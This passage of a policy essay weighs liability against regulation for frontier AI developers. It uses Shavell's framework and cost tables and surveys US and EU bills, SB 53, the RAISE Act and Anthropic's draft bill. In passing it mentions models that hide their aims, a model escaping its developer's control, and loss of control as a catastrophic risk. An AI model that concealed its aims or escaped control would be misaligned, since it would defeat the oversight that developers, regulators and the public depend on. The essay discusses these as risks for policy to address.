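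Liability leaves a company free to choose its precautions, which is usually an advantage because a company tends to know its own activity better than a regulator does. An AI developer, for example, can see its training methods, unreleased models and test results. But the government may know more about some dangers, such as how far an AI system's advice would help someone build a biological weapon, because much of the relevant information is secret. Neither the developer nor the government knows enough about whether a model is hiding its aims.

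Developers' inability to pay for very large harms is a reason to favour regulation over liability, because a regulator can order a company to test a model whether the company has $1 billion or $100 billion.

The earlier illustration of an AI release shows how these first two considerations trade off. Suppose one developer's model could cause $200 billion of harm and another's could cause $2,000 billion. Each developer knows its own risk, but the regulator knows only the average and can't tell which developer is which. It therefore has to set one standard for both. The table gives the total cost of care and expected harm for the two developers, in billions of dollars. The last column raises the larger harm to $20,000 billion.

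| Policy | Larger harm is $2,000 billion | Larger harm is $20,000 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal care by both | 11.4 | 16.0 |
| One safety standard for both | 13.6 | 22.5 |
| Liability, each developer can lose $965 billion | 12.1 | 49.4 |
| Liability, each developer can lose $130 billion | 34.9 | 311.8 |

If the developers can lose $965 billion, liability beats the regulator's standard in the first column, because the safer developer doesn't pay for precautions it doesn't need. In the second column, liability costs more than twice as much as the standard. If the developers can lose only $130 billion, liability is much worse in both columns. The comparison favors the regulator by assuming it knows the average harm and exactly how much each precaution reduces the risk, whereas a real regulator might order useless tests.

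Another reason to prefer regulation to liability is that those who cause harm may escape a lawsuit. Shavell's examples are harms that are spread over many victims, take many years to appear or are hard to trace. AI could cause harms of all three kinds.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, while a regulator has to inspect everyone. This advantage matters less for the most advanced AI than for cars or restaurants, because so few companies build it. An agency that cost $500 million a year would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of a $2,000 billion catastrophe by 0.025 percentage points. Delaying a model's release could cost much more than running the agency. In the earlier example, three months of extra testing cost a developer's owners $19.3 billion, and customers would also lose the use of the model during that time.

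Shavell's companion paper from the same year, "A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation", finds that using both liability and regulation is generally best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the prospect of damages makes the riskier parties do more than the minimum. This works only if companies remain liable after meeting the standard, since otherwise they have no reason to exceed it. The Illinois bill would remove that liability for the largest harms once a developer met a very low standard, which it could do largely by publishing reports.

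For frontier AI, liability has its clearest advantage over regulation where developers know how to reduce a harm and could pay for the damage. As the harm grows, their inability to pay and the difficulty of suing them both strengthen the case for regulation. Regulators would still need to recognise dangerous models, and no one has shown that they can do this reliably.

### Bills and laws that make it easier to sue

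Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. According to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), the act would clarify when developers are liable for harm caused by their AI agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for catastrophic risks the same day (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

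Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in the Senate in September 2025. It would let people sue AI developers in federal court over defective design or a failure to warn. Foreign developers would have to name someone in the United States to accept lawsuits on their behalf. This would help victims start a case against a company abroad, but not necessarily collect from it.

These proposals address the third of Shavell's considerations, the chance of escaping a lawsuit, but not the second, the inability to pay for the full harm. Suppose that clearer rules raised victims' chance of winning from 30% to 60%. A developer with $130 billion would then expect to pay $12 billion instead of $6 billion after a $20 billion accident, and $78 billion instead of $39 billion after a $2,000 billion disaster. That would strengthen deterrence considerably, but $78 billion is less than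 4% of the harm from the disaster. A start-up with $1 billion would expect to pay at most $0.6 billion after either event.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive has the same limitation. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. The manufacturer is strictly liable if a defective product kills or injures someone, damages private property or destroys personal data. If the technical evidence is too complex, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

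The directive also removes member states' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical defective products at €70 million or more. This gives large developers more reason to be careful, but bankruptcy still limits how much victims can collect. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim against its importer, which could be a local subsidiary with few assets.

The directive also allows only individuals to claim, so a hospital or power company has to use national law. And in most member states, manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer whose model had aims that no known test could detect might use this defence, and if it succeeded, the developer would owe nothing under the directive, however rich it was.

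Constantin is only half right that Europe has made the choice Sacks wants. The EU applies stricter product liability to software than most American states do, and it also has the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal for a second liability law, which would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases.

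### Reporting duties and powers to block a release

Two American states have laws aimed at catastrophic risk, but neither law gives victims a new claim for damages. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. At its revenue rate for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in that amount in about eight minutes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

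Every large developer can pay these fines, and the state does not have to wait for a disaster to collect them. But the fines punish failures to plan and report, and they are far too small to reflect the harm a dangerous model might do. The reports may be more useful than the fines, because they give courts evidence of what a developer knew.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were considering going further, with a "duty of care" that would require the most advanced developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions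 (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

In ordinary negligence law, victims can enforce a duty of care by suing. Under the draft, the government would apparently enforce it, and the negotiators had not published a text showing whether victims could too. The draft would also override state AI laws. If it overrode state damages claims without replacing them, it would remove a safeguard against smaller harms while adding one against the largest.

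Anthropic's own draft bill would also let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, reports that developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models regularly. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, calls the bill "a bad joke" and quotes Politico's observation that its thresholds mirror California's.

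Those thresholds are low compared with what Anthropic could pay, since $1 billion is less than 1% of its cash. The power would therefore cover many harms that liability can already deter, as well as those it can't. The requirement that the danger be imminent is a bigger problem. By the time officials can show that a model is about to escape its developer's control, it may be too late for a court hearing.

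Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company had shown the draft to only a few congressional offices and that the draft left out some things it would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so a weak draft could become the starting point for negotiations.

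The draft still marks a change in how much Anthropic relies on liability. In 2024 the company asked California to amend an earlier bill, SB 1047, by removing most enforcement that could occur before any harm and holding developers responsible for the catastrophes they caused. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development overall. None of the five is a rule about damages or insurance. If the government enforced them, they would restrain even a developer that could never pay for a disaster.

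### Making developers show they can pay

The table shows what each measure does and whether a developer would have to hold assets, buy insurance or pay in advance for possible harm. "None reported" means published accounts of a draft mention no such requirement.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect | Assets, insurance or advance payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act, US House | Draft released in October 2026 | Makes it easier to sue developers | None reported |
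| AI LEAD Act, US Senate | Introduced in September 2025, not passed | Creates a federal right to sue | None |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | In negotiation in September 2026, no text published by then | Duty to prevent catastrophes, power to block models | None reported |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Shown to some congressional offices | Testing, outside evaluators, power to block models | None reported |
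| Amodei's five principles | Essay, November 2026 | Audits, evaluators and limits on speed | None among the five |
| California SB 53 | In force | Safety plans, incident reports, fines | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety plans, incident reports, fines | None |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 | Strict liability for defective software | None |
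| Illinois SB 3444 | Proposed, apparently not enacted | Removes liability for some large harms | None |

Legislators have dealt with inability to pay in other AI laws and proposals. Before a company can test a driverless car on California's roads, it must show that it could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. The amount is small, since a jury awarded nearly 50 times as much over a single Tesla crash, but the rule keeps out companies with no means to pay. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, along with strict liability capped at €2 million for deaths and injuries. The European Commission did not adopt the idea. Insurers could have covered such small sums, but the cap would have made the scheme nearly useless against a catastrophe.

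SB 1047 would have required courts to make a developer's affiliated companies pay as well if the developer had arranged its companies to avoid liability unreasonably and victims or the state could not collect as a result. This would have stopped a rich group from avoiding liability by using a poor AI subsidiary, but victims and the state still couldn't have collected more than the whole group had. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

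The EU directive lets member states compensate victims who cannot collect because the liable companies are bankrupt or no longer exist. A state may use an existing scheme or create a new one, preferably without public money. It could use this clause to make AI developers pay into a fund before any accident. But the directive does not require such a fund, and charging every developer the same amount would not reward those that take more care.

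A duty to insure would be simple to add to the American bills, but the amount would be hard to choose. A $20 billion requirement would mainly bind start-ups, while a $2 trillion requirement would amount to a ban because no developer could meet it. To prevent harms that large without banning development, legislators need a licensing rule, a power to block releases or a fee paid before training. The first two are much closer to what Congress has been discussing.

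Congress is unlikely to settle the question this year. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation has largely stalled and that Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then. Democratic leaders say they want an AI law, but the president could veto one, and his administration still prefers to rely on liability.
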